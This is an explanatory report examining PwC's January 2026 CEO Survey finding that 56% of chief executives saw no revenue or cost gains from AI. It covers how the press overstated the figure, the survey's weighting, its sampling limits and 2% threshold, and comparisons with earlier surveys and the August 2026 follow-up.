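# PwC's January 2026 CEO Survey and the Returns Companies Get from AI

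## The survey and what it reported about AI

Each year, the professional services firm PwC asks chief executives around the world about their companies' prospects, worries and plans. It published the 29th edition of this Global CEO Survey on 19 January 2026. Of the CEOs surveyed, 56% reported that artificial intelligence (AI) had brought their company neither higher revenue nor lower costs in the previous 12 months, while 12% reported that it had brought both. Journalists immediately treated the 56% figure as a verdict on corporate spending on AI. How well the figure supports that verdict depends on what PwC asked, whom it asked, and how quickly spending on a new technology can affect a company's results.

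The figure mainly concerns AI adopters, because PwC asked CEOs what AI had done for their own companies. Adopters are companies that buy AI or use it in their own business, such as a bank that gives its staff a chatbot or an insurer that uses software to read claims. AI suppliers sell the models, software or computing power, and the sample presumably includes some of them, since it includes technology companies. The distinction matters because a supplier may prosper for years while its customers gain little, and an adopter may benefit from a tool that its maker sells at a loss.

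### PwC and its interest in AI

PwC is one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, with Deloitte, EY and KPMG. ITWeb's *PwC Africa pledges continued AI investment* (2026) ranks it as the second-largest professional services network in the world. Its more than 364,000 people audit companies' accounts, advise on tax, law and mergers, and work as management consultants, according to the press release for the survey, PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026). Its revenue in the year to 30 June 2026 was a record $60.2 billion, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026*.

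For the 2026 edition, PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025, and weighted the global figures by the size of each country's economy. It held the results until the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, which ran from 19 to 23 January. PwC's *Turning AI into advantage* (2026) describes the launch there on the opening day. The date suits PwC because many chief executives, who are the survey's subjects and readers as well as PwC's customers, are in Davos that week, along with much of the world's business press. Reporters from German, British, Turkish, Indian and Emirati outlets questioned PwC's leaders at the launch.

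PwC also earns money from AI adoption. It advertises services ranging from writing a company's AI strategy to "end-to-end implementation", and the survey report's web page ends with a link to them. On the day of the launch, PwC also published *Turn insight into action* (2026), an article that urges CEOs to go further with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Executives in a separate PwC poll had named cost and cybersecurity as obstacles. The article treats these mostly as "safe excuses" and promises that a well-designed implementation can pay for itself "within months".

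PwC's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt the count of answers, since a firm that only wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to publish the 56% figure. The interest matters more for the advice PwC bases on that count. The finding that most companies are struggling with AI is useful to a consultancy, and PwC sells the remedy it recommends, which is better preparation followed by wider use.

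### What the CEOs answered

The full report, PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), gives five headline results on AI.

| Effect of AI on the company in the last 12 months | Share of CEOs |
|---|---|
| Higher revenue | 30% |
| Lower costs | 26% |
| Higher costs | 22% |
| Both higher revenue and lower costs | 12% |
| Neither higher revenue nor lower costs | 56% |

The rows overlap. CEOs who reported both gains appear in the first two rows as well as the fourth, and a company whose costs rose may appear in the last row or, if its revenue also rose, in the first. The 22% of CEOs who reported that AI had so far raised their costs deserve more attention than they received, because almost as many reported higher costs as lower ones.

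Each of these figures rests on a CEO's own statement, so "reported gain" is a more exact term for the positive answers than "gain". PwC's own case illustrates how hard it can be to judge AI's effect. At the launch, its global chairman, Mohamed Kande, said that more than 300,000 of its people use ChatGPT or have access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Bramwell put revenue growth in the firm's next results at 3.5% in local currencies. Working out how much of that growth came from AI would require knowing what PwC's clients would have bought if the firm had not used AI. The CEOs who answered in the autumn of 2025 faced the same problem, and could err in either direction, by crediting AI with sales that would have come anyway or by missing small savings scattered across departments.

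The headline questions also did not cover return on investment, which is the gain from a spending decision minus its cost, divided by its cost. Suppose a retailer spends $1 million on an AI tool and earns $600,000 more profit from extra sales, before subtracting the tool's cost. Its return is minus 40%, yet its CEO could truthfully report higher revenue from AI. Another retailer might spend $10,000 and save $15,000, a return of 50%, but see no difference in its total costs. Higher revenue and lower costs are signs that an investment may be paying off, but they do not measure its return.

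Two other results from the survey set the scene. PwC asked the CEOs to pick the question that concerned them most, and 42% chose whether they were transforming their business fast enough to keep up with technology, including AI. The next most common worries, about the company's capacity to innovate and its longer-term viability, drew 29% each. The CEOs were also gloomy about sales. Only 30% were very or extremely confident that their revenue would grow over the next 12 months, down from 38% a year earlier and from 56% in 2022. (By coincidence 30% and 56% are also the shares who saw higher revenue from AI and who saw no gain from it. The pairs have nothing to do with each other.)

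### How PwC's chairman read the result

Kande discussed the finding several times that week, consistently arguing that the technology works but most companies have not yet changed enough to profit from it. "It (AI) is working and it is here to stay," he told the news conference in Davos, according to the Reuters report *CEO Confidence in Revenue Growth Lowest in 5 Years* (John, 2026). In the press release, he called 2026 "a decisive year for AI" and described a small group of companies with measurable returns moving ahead of many others that were "struggling to move beyond pilots". A pilot is a small trial that lets a company test a tool before paying to introduce it everywhere, so even a successful one will seldom noticeably change the whole company's revenue or costs.

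Kande told Brady and Lichtenberg (2026), in *PwC’s global chairman says most leaders have forgotten ‘the basics’*, that companies were stuck because AI had moved so fast that people forgot what any new technology requires: clean data, sound business processes and governance. He told Yin (2026), in *Chinese CEOs Are Particularly Optimistic About AI's Future, PwC's Global Chairman Says*, that a company is mistaken if it hands AI to its staff, carries on as before and assumes a benefit will follow: "It does not work that way." He compared adopting AI to businesses' earlier move to the internet and to company-wide software for planning and customer records, which he said also required changes in people and processes.

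The survey offers some support for the view that companies were still early in adopting AI. At most 22% of CEOs said they applied AI to a large or very large extent in any one of the business areas PwC listed, and 19% said so for their company's own products and services. In a separate PwC poll of workers in 2025, 14% said they used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, every day. If use is that limited, the lack of an effect on company-wide revenue is weak evidence about what the tools can do where people use them.

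The 56% figure is also weak evidence for Kande's reading. A CEO may report no gain because the company neglected its data and processes, but also because it spent very little, started only a few months before, or bought a tool that did the job badly, and the figure does not separate these cases. PwC also compares the 12% of companies with both gains, which it calls the vanguard, with the rest, but that is a different finding and needs its own assessment.

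At PwC's launch, a reporter from the Indian channel ET Now asked Kande when the capital spending on AI would make money. He advised against setting any date, because short-term goals might lead people to stop investing. One problem was that both the question and the answer treated the companies that use AI and those that supply it as one group. Kande talked about data centres, chips, energy and language models, most of which suppliers pay for, and about making AI affordable for the companies that use it. Whether a data centre earns back its cost is a separate question from whether an insurer gains from its claims software. Still, a board that invests without a date has no point at which it could conclude that the investment had failed. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the promise of payback within months that PwC published the same day.

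### How the press worded it

News reports shortened the finding, and most made it sound stronger. ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI* reported that 56% had seen "zero cost or revenue improvements". TechCentral.ie (2026) ran the headline "Most CEOs see no return on AI investments". A Fortune (2026) newsletter item reported that more than half of companies said they were getting "nothing" out of AI. It put the word in quotation marks as if the CEOs had used it, but PwC's press release and report contain no such answer. The Week's *CEO confidence dips in revenue growth prospects* (2026) stayed closer to the source, with a headline about CEOs "yet to see AI returns".

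"Zero" and "nothing" are too strong because the answer PwC offered also covered small changes. PwC's *29th CEO Survey*, which gives the British results, says that 74% of CEOs reported "little to no change" in revenue due to AI and 60% reported the same for costs. Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI* says PwC counted only changes of 2% or more as an increase or decrease. A company with a real but smaller gain could therefore be among the 56% reporting no revenue gains.

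PwC is partly responsible for the confusion because it described the same group in several ways. In the press release, it said they were seeing "no significant financial benefit to date". John dropped the word "significant", which had allowed for small gains. In the full report, PwC wrote that most companies "aren't yet seeing a financial return", so writers who reported "no return" were following PwC's own summary, even though PwC had asked about revenue and costs.

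Some outlets also described how CEOs felt. ITPro called them "fed up" and disappointed with AI, TechCentral.ie reported "dissatisfaction", and Tangermann's *Majority of CEOs Alarmed as AI Delivers No Financial Returns* described alarm. Computing's *Corporate leaders question returns from heavy AI spending, research* said a growing number of bosses were "questioning the business case". None of the published results measures satisfaction with AI, and a CEO who reports no gain after 12 months may not be disappointed if they did not expect one yet. The closest measure of mood is the 42% who worried most about whether they were changing fast enough. That answer fits Tangermann's article reasonably well, since the article makes clear that the alarm is about falling behind. It fits "fed up" much less well, because people who have lost patience with a technology do not usually worry that they are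 adopting it too slowly.

Some coverage also misstated the figures. Brady and Lichtenberg wrote that only 10% to 12% of companies saw benefits on the revenue or cost side, but 30% reported higher revenue, 26% reported lower costs, and 12% reported both. Computing took the 26% to be companies with lower costs alone, although it includes those whose revenue also rose. Search Engine Journal left costs out of its headline, which made the result look better than it was, because about 70% of CEOs did not report higher revenue.

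Tangermann also linked the survey to the complaint that gains in productivity from AI "remain elusive". Labour productivity is output per worker, and analysts often measure it as a company's sales divided by its number of employees. It can rise without either of the gains that PwC counted. For example, if a company keeps its sales level with fewer staff but spends as much on AI tools as it saves in wages, its sales per employee rise while its revenue and costs stay the same. Its CEO, answering PwC accurately, would be among the 56%.

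## How the 56% figure was produced

To produce the 56% figure, PwC asked thousands of chief executives to judge how AI had affected their companies' revenue and costs. It then sorted the answers using a 2% cut-off and weighted each country's answers by the size of its economy. The cut-off probably matters most, because it can put a company with a highly profitable AI project in the same group as one whose project failed.

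### Who took part

PwC Research, the firm's in-house survey unit, collected the answers over six weeks in the autumn of 2025. PwC reports that 30% of the CEOs ran organisations with annual revenue of up to $100 million, 35% between $100 million and $1 billion, 22% between $1 billion and $10 billion, 4% between $10 billion and $25 billion, and 2% $25 billion or more. The remaining 7% presumably gave no figure. The typical respondent therefore ran a substantial company, but few ran the kind of global corporation that people may associate with Davos.

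Sixty per cent of the organisations were privately owned. Private companies generally publish less about their finances than listed ones, so outsiders could rarely have checked these CEOs' answers against accounts, even if they knew who the CEOs were. The sample also included leaders of government and public-sector bodies, and for some of them "revenue" may mean a budget set by the state.

Some respondents hardly used AI. PwC Korea's *PwC 제29차 글로벌 CEO 설문조사*, the Korean edition of the survey report, limits its chart on how well prepared companies were for AI to the 4,193 CEOs who had applied AI, at least to a limited extent, in one or more areas of the business. That leaves out 261 CEOs, or about 6% of the sample. The chart on revenue and costs has no such limit, so CEOs whose companies did not use AI are presumably among the 56% who saw no gain from it. Excluding them would lower the figure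 to about 53%. This is a rough estimate because the 261 is an unweighted count and the 56% is weighted.

### Weighting by the size of the economy

PwC measured each economy by its nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year at current prices.

Suppose a survey covers only two countries. Country A has an economy of $20 trillion, and 100 of its CEOs answer, of whom 65 report no gain from AI. Country B has an economy of $5 trillion, and 300 of its CEOs answer, of whom 135, or 45%, report no gain. A plain count gives 200 out of 400, or 50%. With GDP weighting, country A makes up 80% of the result and country B 20%:

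0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61%

The figure has risen by 11 percentage points, with no change in the answers, because each CEO in country A now counts as much as 12 CEOs in country B.

PwC has good reason to weight the answers, because otherwise the global figure would depend heavily on where the firm happened to find the most willing CEOs. The drawback is that a few people in a large economy, and any oddities in their answers, can have a large effect on the result. The 400 answers in the example give only about as much precision as 153 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). PwC's description of its method does not include the weights, so readers cannot make the same calculation for the real survey.

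PwC weights its global figures but not its figures for single countries or industries. PwC Japan (2026) counted 139 Japanese CEOs in the sample, about 3% of the total. In the global figures, PwC weights their answers to match Japan's share of the combined economy of the countries surveyed, but in Japan's own figures each CEO counts equally. With only 139 answers, chance alone could move a Japanese percentage by about eight points in either direction, so a gap of a few points between one country and the world means little.

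The weights also don't account for company size. Within a country, the chief executive of a firm with $50 million in revenue counts as much as the chief executive of one with $50 billion. PwC adjusts for company size and industry in its regressions comparing groups of companies, but its description of the global percentages mentions only GDP. The 56% is therefore a share of chief executives, and the share of the world's business activity or AI spending that brought no gain could be quite different.

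### The CEOs who did not answer

Sampling error is the chance difference between the result from a sample and the result from the whole group it represents. If PwC had picked 4,454 CEOs at random and counted them equally, the usual 95% margin of error around the 56% would be about 1.5 points. The GDP weights widen that margin. If they cut the effective sample size to 1,500, it would be about 2.5 points, and a majority would still have reported no gain.

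Self-selection is a more serious problem, because the survey covers only CEOs who agreed to take part. PwC's description of its method does not include how many it approached or how many declined. If half of 10,000 CEOs had gained from AI, and 12% of those answered the survey but only 10% of the others did, PwC would receive 600 answers from the first group and 500 from the second. It would report that 45% had seen no gain, when the true figure was 50%. This two-point difference in response rates would produce an error more than three times the margin of error for a random sample of PwC's size. Inviting more CEOs would not help, because the larger sample would have the same imbalance.

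The direction of any such error is unknown. CEOs who are proud of their AI projects may be more likely to respond, which would make the 56% too low. It would be too high if CEOs whose projects are in trouble respond more often, perhaps because they want to use PwC's report to compare themselves with rivals. PwC's own clients may also respond more often than other CEOs, and they may spend more or less on AI.

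Other researchers disclose more about their response rates. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked American finance chiefs about AI through the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with two regional Federal Reserve banks. Their *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* reports that 602 of about 2,500 panel members answered, or 24%, and that the rate was 45% among recently active members. Readers can use a response rate to judge how much self-selection is possible, though it cannot rule self-selection out.

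PwC's *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026) gives some indication of the size of the problem. It reports on 351 of the same CEOs, whom PwC surveyed again in the early summer of 2026. In the original survey, 39% of these 351 had been very or extremely confident about their revenue over the following 12 months, compared with PwC's published figure of 30% for the whole survey. Both percentages come from the same question in the same six weeks, so a change of mood cannot explain the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since the margin of error for 351 people is about five points. Part of the gap may come from weighting, because PwC does not mention any weights for the smaller group. The rest probably reflects who was willing to answer a second time. If more confident CEOs were more willing to do so, the CEOs who answered the original survey may also have differed from those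 who didn't, in ways that nobody outside PwC can identify.

### The question and the 2% rule

The Korean edition prints the question above the chart. In translation, it asks what impact AI has had on the company's revenue and costs over the last 12 months. The Japanese edition, PwC's *「AI時代」、不確実性を乗り越える* (2026), has the same question and global results.

A note under the Korean chart confirms the 2% rule that Search Engine Journal reported and defines "no change" as anything from a 2% fall to a 2% rise. PwC's British wording, "little to no change", is therefore more accurate. According to the British results, many of the reported revenue gains were small, which suggests that CEOs chose from a scale with several steps and PwC then grouped their choices into three answers for the chart.

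The note gives no base for the 2%, but it is most naturally read as a percentage of the company's total revenue or total costs. On that reading, a company with $100 million in revenue needs $2 million in additional sales from AI before its CEO can report an increase, and a company with $25 billion needs $500 million. A large company that tries AI in one department, such as customer service in one country, could cut that department's budget by a third and still lower its total costs by much less than 2%.

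The 12-month period makes the question even harder to answer. It ran from autumn 2024 to autumn 2025, with the exact dates depending on when the CEO answered, so it did not match most companies' financial years. Even the overall change in revenue over those months might have taken some work to establish, let alone AI's part in it. Many CEOs probably gave an informed impression, which the 2% rule makes look more precise than it was.

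### Nine combinations of answers

Each CEO gave one answer about revenue and another about costs, so there are nine possible combinations. The Korean and Japanese editions both print the share of CEOs worldwide who gave each combination.

| | Revenue fell | Revenue unchanged | Revenue rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs fell** | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| **Costs unchanged** | 0% | 42% | 8% |
| **Costs rose** | 1% | 12% | 9% |

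Most of the 56% comes from the 42% of CEOs who reported no change in either revenue or costs. Another 12% reported higher costs with unchanged revenue, and 1% reported higher costs with lower revenue. These add up to 55%, a point below the headline figure. Rounding can explain the difference, and the Korean chart also leaves out CEOs who answered "don't know". PwC's Turkish summary gives the global figure as 55% and the share with higher revenue as 29% instead of 30%, both of which match the table's totals.

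About three-quarters of the CEOs who supposedly got "nothing" from AI reported no difference large enough to count. Nearly a quarter of them said AI had left their company worse off on at least one of the two measures, with no gain on the other.

The headline figures give the same split. The 30% with higher revenue and the 26% with lower costs each include the 12% with both gains, so 30 + 26 − 12 = 44% had at least one gain and 56% had neither.

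PwC's press release gives a different figure, with 33% of CEOs reporting gains in "either cost or revenue". The table suggests that these are the CEOs who reported a gain on at least one measure and no deterioration on the other (12 + 13 + 8 = 33%). This would leave out the 9% whose revenue and costs both rose and the 1% whose revenue and costs both fell. PwC's August 2026 follow-up fits this explanation, because it describes "about one-third" of CEOs as having reported revenue gains, cost reductions "or both". A weaker explanation is that PwC meant exactly one gain, in which case the headline figures would give 44 − 12 = 32%, and rounding could account for the remaining point. On the first explanation, the share of companies that gained from AI is 44% or 33%, depending on whether higher revenue still counts as a gain when costs have risen too.

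The 22% of CEOs who reported higher costs include some whose revenue also rose. From the headline figures alone, the share with higher costs but no extra revenue could be anywhere from 4% to 22%. The minimum is 4% because 30% of CEOs had higher revenue and 12% had both higher revenue and lower costs, so at most 18% could have had both higher revenue and higher costs. The table puts the actual share at 12 + 1 = 13%. Any report that gives it as 22% includes the 9% whose revenue also rose, and for some of them revenue may have risen by much more than costs.

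PwC calls the 12% of CEOs who reported both gains the "vanguard". The table shows that 30% reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs. If the two gains were unrelated, about 8% of CEOs would have reported both, since 30% of 26% is 7.8%. The actual figure is about one and a half times that. Perhaps some companies are better than others at using AI. CEOs who admire the technology may also credit it with improvements that had other causes.

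Admiration for AI cannot fully explain the answers, though. Among CEOs who reported higher revenue, about 31% also reported higher costs, compared with about 19% of the others. A CEO who only wanted to praise AI would be unlikely to say it raised costs. A simpler explanation is that some companies used AI heavily enough to change their revenue and costs, for better or worse, while many others barely used it. Heavy users would then be more likely to report both gains, even if they were not especially good at using AI.

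### What 2% means in dollars

The 2% threshold can be high for an ordinary company. In the CFO Survey, the median firm had revenue of $46 million, and median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000. For a company with both of these figures, a 2% increase in revenue would be $920,000, about 26 times its planned AI spending.

Suppose this company spends the $35,000 on software that helps its staff write sales proposals. The proposals bring in $350,000 in extra sales, of which the company keeps $105,000 after the cost of delivering what it sold. Subtracting the price of the software leaves $70,000, a return on investment of 200%. But revenue has risen by only 0.8%, and costs have also risen by far less than 2%. The CEO would have to answer "no change" to both parts of PwC's question and would be counted in the 56%.

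The comparison favors PwC's rule because it uses planned spending for 2026. PwC asked about a period that fell mostly in 2025, when median AI spending in the CFO Survey was $2,000. Revenue of $920,000 is 460 times that amount. More than 40% of the companies spent nothing in 2025, which pulls the median down.

The two medians in this example need not belong to the same firm, since a company with median revenue may spend much more or much less than $35,000 on AI. The CFO Survey also covers American companies that are smaller than those in PwC's sample, where most CEOs ran organisations with revenue above $100 million. Larger companies spend more on AI. Baslandze and colleagues found median planned spending of $300,000 among firms with at least 500 employees. But for a company with revenue of $100 million, the 2% threshold is $2 million, nearly seven times that amount. Profitable projects too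 small to count could easily be common among PwC's 56%, though the example cannot show how many companies had one.

The same comparison raises a doubt about the CEOs who reported higher costs. In the CFO Survey, average planned AI spending was $8.3 million and average revenue was $3.5 billion. A few very large companies dominate both averages, but planned spending was still only about a quarter of 1% of revenue. A company would normally have to spend several times that proportion for AI to raise its total costs by 2% or more, so it is surprising that 22% of CEOs in PwC's survey reported such a rise. Some may run young or unusually ambitious companies, and others may have included the cost of consultants, new staff or work on old computer systems. But some may have noticed that AI spending was growing and answered "increase" without working out whether it had raised total costs by 2%. If so,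 other CEOs may have reported gains without checking the size either, and some of the 30% with higher revenue would not meet PwC's definition.

Even with exact answers, PwC could not tell what happened to a company's profit. Take a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million. If AI raises its revenue by 1.5% and lowers its costs by 1.5%, profit grows from $10 million to $12.85 million, an increase of more than a quarter, but PwC would still count the company among those with no gain. If AI instead adds $3 million to revenue and $4 million to costs, profit falls by $1 million, and PwC would count the company among the 30% with higher revenue. PwC also did not ask how much companies had spent on AI, which is needed to calculate a return. A CEO whose company had spent $50 million on AI and one whose company had bought a few chatbot subscriptions would have given the same answers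 if neither had seen a change in revenue or costs.

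## How CEOs' answers to PwC changed from 2024 to August 2026

PwC has asked CEOs about AI's effect on company results in each annual survey since the one it published in January 2024, and it asked 351 of the same CEOs again in the early summer of 2026. Roughly a third of CEOs reported a clear financial gain each time PwC asked about results. These figures are only loosely comparable because PwC changed the technology it asked about, the results it asked about and how large a change had to be to count.

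### What CEOs expected in January 2024

For the first survey in the series, PwC surveyed 4,702 CEOs in 105 countries between 2 October and 10 November 2023, according to *Economic Optimism Doubles In 2024, Business Concerns Rise* (Cheesley, 2024). ChatGPT had then been public for less than a year. PwC asked the CEOs to predict how far generative AI would increase or decrease certain things in their company over the next 12 months, according to its report on the survey, *Thriving in an age of continuous reinvention*. Of the CEOs, 64% expected their employees to use their time more efficiently, 46% expected higher profitability and 41% expected higher revenue.

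These forecasts were ambitious because PwC counted only a change of 5% or more as an increase. A company with $100 million in revenue would have needed at least $5 million in extra sales from generative AI within a year. Only 32% of the CEOs agreed that their company had adopted the technology across the business. A quarter of the CEOs expected it to reduce their headcount by at least 5% in 2024.

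### What CEOs reported in January 2025

A year later, between 1 October and 8 November 2024, PwC surveyed 4,701 CEOs in 109 countries and territories. It weighted the global figures by GDP, as it did in the 2026 edition. In *Reinvention on the edge of tomorrow* (PwC, 2025), 56% of CEOs said generative AI had made employees' use of time more efficient, 34% said it had raised profitability and 32% said it had raised revenue.

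All three figures fell short of the forecasts, by 8 points for efficiency, 12 for profitability and 9 for revenue. The forecast for jobs was even less accurate: 13% of CEOs said generative AI had reduced their headcount, while 17% said AI had increased it.

The forecasts and the results come from two separate surveys, and PwC does not report how many CEOs took part in both. Its press release, which Outsourcing Today reprinted as *Nearly three-in-five CEOs optimistic about global economic outlook* (2025), is nonetheless written as if PwC had asked the same CEOs whether their forecasts had come true. The shortfall shows that CEOs as a group had expected too much, but not how many individual CEOs were wrong, since some who expected no gains may have had them.

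Despite this disappointment, 49% of CEOs in the same survey expected generative AI to raise profitability over the following 12 months, up slightly from 46% a year before. PwC never published a result to compare with that 49%, because in the next survey it asked about costs instead of profitability.

In January 2025, 56% of CEOs said generative AI had made their employees more efficient, and in January 2026, 56% said they had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. The same company could belong to both groups, so the two figures don't show that a majority gained from AI and then lost those gains. For example, an insurer whose staff write letters in half the time would belong to both if it kept the same staff and sold the same number of policies.

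### Which answers can be compared

The differences are easier to see side by side. The table leaves out the follow-up of August 2026, which needs separate treatment.

| | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI | Generative AI | AI of any kind |
| Period | Next 12 months | Last 12 months | Last 12 months |
| Smallest increase counted | 5% | "Slightly" | 2% |
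| Employees' time more efficient | 64% (expected) | 56% | No figure |
| Higher profitability | 46% (expected) | 34% | No figure |
| Higher revenue | 41% (expected) | 32% | 30% |
| Lower costs | No figure | No figure | 26% |

Revenue is the only result with a figure in all three columns. The fall from 32% to 30% is too small to mean much. Chance alone could produce a difference of almost two points between two random samples of this size, and the GDP weights widen that margin. If the weights cut each sample to an effective 1,500 CEOs, as in the earlier example, the margin would be a little over three points.

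The changes in wording add more doubt than chance does. "AI of any kind" includes older tools, such as software that predicts demand or detects fraud, so the broader term should have raised the 2026 figure. The effect of the cut-off is less clear. PwC's January 2025 report counted every CEO who said revenue had increased "slightly", "moderately" or "significantly", and its chart gives no percentage for "slightly". The same chart repeats the 2024 forecasts under these three labels, although PwC had earlier described those forecasts as increases of 5% or more, so "slightly" may have started at 5% in both years. If it did, the 2026 survey made it easier to report a gain, by covering more kinds of AI and lowering the cut-off, yet no more CEOs reported one. If CEOs could call a 1% rise "slight" in 2025, the cut-off was higher in 2026, and the steady figure may hide some progress.

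Many CEOs probably chose "slightly" because they thought generative AI had helped a little, regardless of the questionnaire's cut-off. It is hard to believe that a third of the world's companies added 5% to their revenue with the technology in 2024.

A second, indirect comparison uses profitability. In the January 2026 results, AI should have raised profit at the 33% of companies with a gain and no deterioration. At another 10%, revenue and costs moved in the same direction, so profit could have risen or fallen. That puts the share with higher profit from AI between 33% and 43%, leaving aside changes too small for PwC to count. The year before, the figure was 34%. On this evidence, the results did not get worse and may have improved.

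PwC's tone changed much more. It emphasized efficiency in 2025 and financial results in 2026. In its January 2025 press release, PwC announced that CEOs were "seeing tangible impacts" from generative AI. But in a passage of advice in the report published that day, it acknowledged that "almost two-thirds of companies" had yet to see concrete financial results from the technology. That is a larger share than the 56% that drew so much attention 12 months later.

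Far more companies were using AI by then, which makes the flat results more striking. PwC UK's *UK CEOs ahead of global peers on GenAI adoption* (2025) reports that 83% of companies worldwide had adopted generative AI "to some extent", up from 32% a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from wording, since adopting a tool to some extent is less than adopting it across the company. Britain was ahead at 93%, but in the next survey only 21% of British CEOs reported higher revenue from AI. Swiss companies also had one of the highest adoption rates in the 2025 edition, according to PwC Switzerland's *Innovating through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), but a year later 16% of their CEOs reported higher revenue, compared with 29% worldwide. Only 81 Swiss CEOs answered, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide.

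### The follow-up of August 2026

PwC's CEO Survey Snapshot is the only one of these surveys designed to question the same people twice. Between 15 May and 22 June 2026, about eight months after the main survey, 351 of the original CEOs in 59 countries answered five more questions. PwC (2026) reported that AI had lowered costs at 18% of their companies, raised revenue at 4% and done both at 9%. The 9% with both gains is larger than the 4% with higher revenue, so the three groups must be separate, and together they make up 31% of the companies.

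PwC compared this with the "about one-third" it gave for late 2025, evidently the stricter figure of 33%, and concluded that the overall picture had not changed dramatically. The comparison looks different if the late-2025 figure is instead the 44% who had reported any gain.

| | Late 2025, any gain | Late 2025, no offsetting loss | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs only | 14% | 13% | 18% |
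| Higher revenue only | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Both | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Total | 43% | 33% | 31% |

The first column adds up to 43%, not 44%, because of rounding. The share of companies that benefited barely changed if PwC also applied the stricter rule in the summer, but fell by more than a quarter if PwC counted any gain.

On either reading, fewer CEOs reported higher revenue. Under the stricter rule, the share fell from 20% to 13%, while the share with lower costs rose slightly, from 25% to 27%. PwC does not discuss this shift. It matters more than the steady total because a company cannot cut more than it spends, and many of the hopes for AI rest on new products and extra sales. Of the same CEOs, 38% said their company had used AI since January to identify and act on new business opportunities, but far fewer reported higher revenue.

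PwC also reported that 39% of the companies had a positive impact from AI and 16% a negative one, but it did not explain why 39% is larger than 31%. The 39% may include companies whose revenue and costs both rose. That group made up 9% of the main survey, so it could account for the eight-point difference. If so, the 39% should be compared with the earlier 44%. There may be another explanation, because PwC's descriptions of the 39% differ. In one place they are companies that "maintained or improved" a positive impact, and in the press release, *CEO confidence holds steady despite geopolitical disruption and rising costs* (2026), they are companies that "now report positive AI outcomes". The 16% covers companies whose results from AI had worsened as well as those whose results had stayed negative, so it might include companies that had only lost an earlier gain.

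Around 70% of the CEOs reported that global shocks had raised their energy and other costs in 2026, and 19% said their energy costs had risen by more than 10%. A CEO facing these increases who credits AI with lower costs is usually comparing the company's actual costs with a guess at what they would have been without AI.

### How much 351 answers can show

The 351 respondents are about 8% of the original sample. The margin of error is about five points, so the true figure behind the 31% could be anywhere from 26% to 36%. The fall from 33% to 31% is therefore too small to show a decline. The drop in revenue gains is larger than chance would normally produce, but only if the 351 resemble the full sample.

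There is reason to think the 351 CEOs who answered the follow-up don't represent the full sample, because their earlier answers show they were more optimistic in late 2025 than CEOs in general. They may also have had better results from AI. If 9% of the CEOs who had reported a gain from AI answered the follow-up, and 7% of the others did, half of the 351 would have started with a gain, compared with 44% of the full sample. The 39% who reported a gain in the summer would then represent a fall of 11 points, not 5. PwC has both sets of answers and could settle this. It published the same 351 CEOs' earlier and later figures for confidence, which show that the share who were very or extremely confident about revenue over the next 12 months rose from 39% to 42%, but it published only their later figures for AI.

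What PwC did publish about individual companies is that 51% had moved between a positive impact, no change and a negative impact since the main survey. PwC takes this to mean that companies are "moving in and out of AI value creation". Some surely were, but CEOs who are unsure of the answer will also change it from one survey to the next. One way to judge the 51% is to ask how many would have moved if the second answer had nothing to do with the first. If 39% of CEOs were in the positive group each time, 16% in the negative group and the remaining 45% in the group with no change, the share who landed in the same group twice by coincidence would be:

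0.39² + 0.16² + 0.45² = 38%

The other 62% would appear to have moved, which is not far above the actual figure of 51%. If PwC counted a move on either revenue or costs, using all nine combinations of answers, random answers would produce about 76%, and the CEOs would look more consistent. Even so, one answer from a CEO seems to be a poor guide to what that CEO will report eight months later.

The share of CEOs reporting lower costs can also fall without any company losing its savings, because the question asks about recent changes. A company that used AI to cut its costs by 5% in the spring of 2025, and has kept them at that level since, could truthfully report lower costs in October 2025 and no change in June 2026. PwC's annual percentages also don't show whether the same companies gained each year. The same third of companies may have gained in both 2024 and 2025, increasing their advantage,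 or a different third may have gained each year, in which case well over half of all companies had benefited at some point.

In the follow-up, PwC gave each company a score for "techno-resilience", which combines long-term thinking, the ability to cope with shocks and what PwC calls AI foundations, such as integrated technology and a clear plan. Among companies with high scores, 55% reported success with AI, compared with 32% of those with low scores. That 23-point gap is too large to put down to the small sample, since chance would account for a gap of only about 13 points even if each group had just 100 or so companies. But the CEOs may have supplied both the information behind the scores and the reports of success, and those who think well of their company's technology may also think well of its results.

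### Newer tools

The 56% figure from January covers the 12 months before the autumn of 2025, so tools released later could not have affected it. In the same survey, 8% of British CEOs said they had deployed AI agents, 36% were at an early stage and 26% were planning to start. For most companies, the 56% therefore reflects results from chatbots, writing assistants and older predictive software.

Patrick Akiki, who leads PwC Switzerland's work with financial firms, said in 2026 that his clients had mainly used AI in the back office and that agents were moving it to the front office, where staff deal with customers. In August, PwC said the technology was still advancing "at speed".

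Better AI tools may take time to affect company accounts. "AI is developing faster than organizations can implement it," said Edwin van Bommel, an AI specialist at PwC Netherlands, in its *PwC's 29th CEO Survey* (2026). The Snapshot is the only one of PwC's surveys that extends into 2026, and its 31% figure provides no evidence that newer tools had yet brought gains to more companies. But it would probably have missed a modest improvement, and a company that introduced agents in the spring would have had only weeks to see any effect before the Snapshot.

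## Which companies reported gains, and PwC's explanation

Reported gains from AI were much more common in some industries and countries than in others. In technology, media and telecoms, 38% of CEOs reported higher revenue from AI, according to PwC (2026). Among CEOs of private equity and investment firms, 82% reported no effect on revenue. PwC attributes gains to using AI widely and preparing for it well. Its surveys show that companies with gains tend to use AI more widely and rate themselves as better prepared, but it is much less certain that these practices produced the gains.

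### Industries

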